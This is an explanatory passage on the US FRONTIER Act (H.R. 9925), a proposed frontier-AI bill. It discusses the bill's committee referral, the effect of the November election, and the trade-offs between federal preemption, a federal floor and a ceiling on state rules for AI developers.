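LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and also to the Science Committee. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not act quickly.

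Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it has not passed will expire. Supporters of preemption could still try to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass before then, as Republicans tried with the defense bill in 2025. Otherwise, Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in a House where Democrats, Trahan's party, set the agenda.

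The election may also change the bill's central bargain. Trahan now wants the bill to set a federal floor, which states could exceed. That would require substantial changes to the July text, which bars new state duties on the three subjects even when they are stricter than the federal ones. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports alongside a longer federal one, and California could require safety plans for models trained with 10^25 operations.

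Developers would then have less reason to support the bill, because they would have to meet the federal requirements, pay for the audits and still follow the strictest state's rules. President Trump would have less reason to sign it, since he wants one national standard, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats could offer a narrower compromise that makes federal rules a ceiling for the models they cover and lets states regulate the rest. That would give the largest labs a single set of rules for their biggest models without leaving smaller but dangerous ones unregulated.
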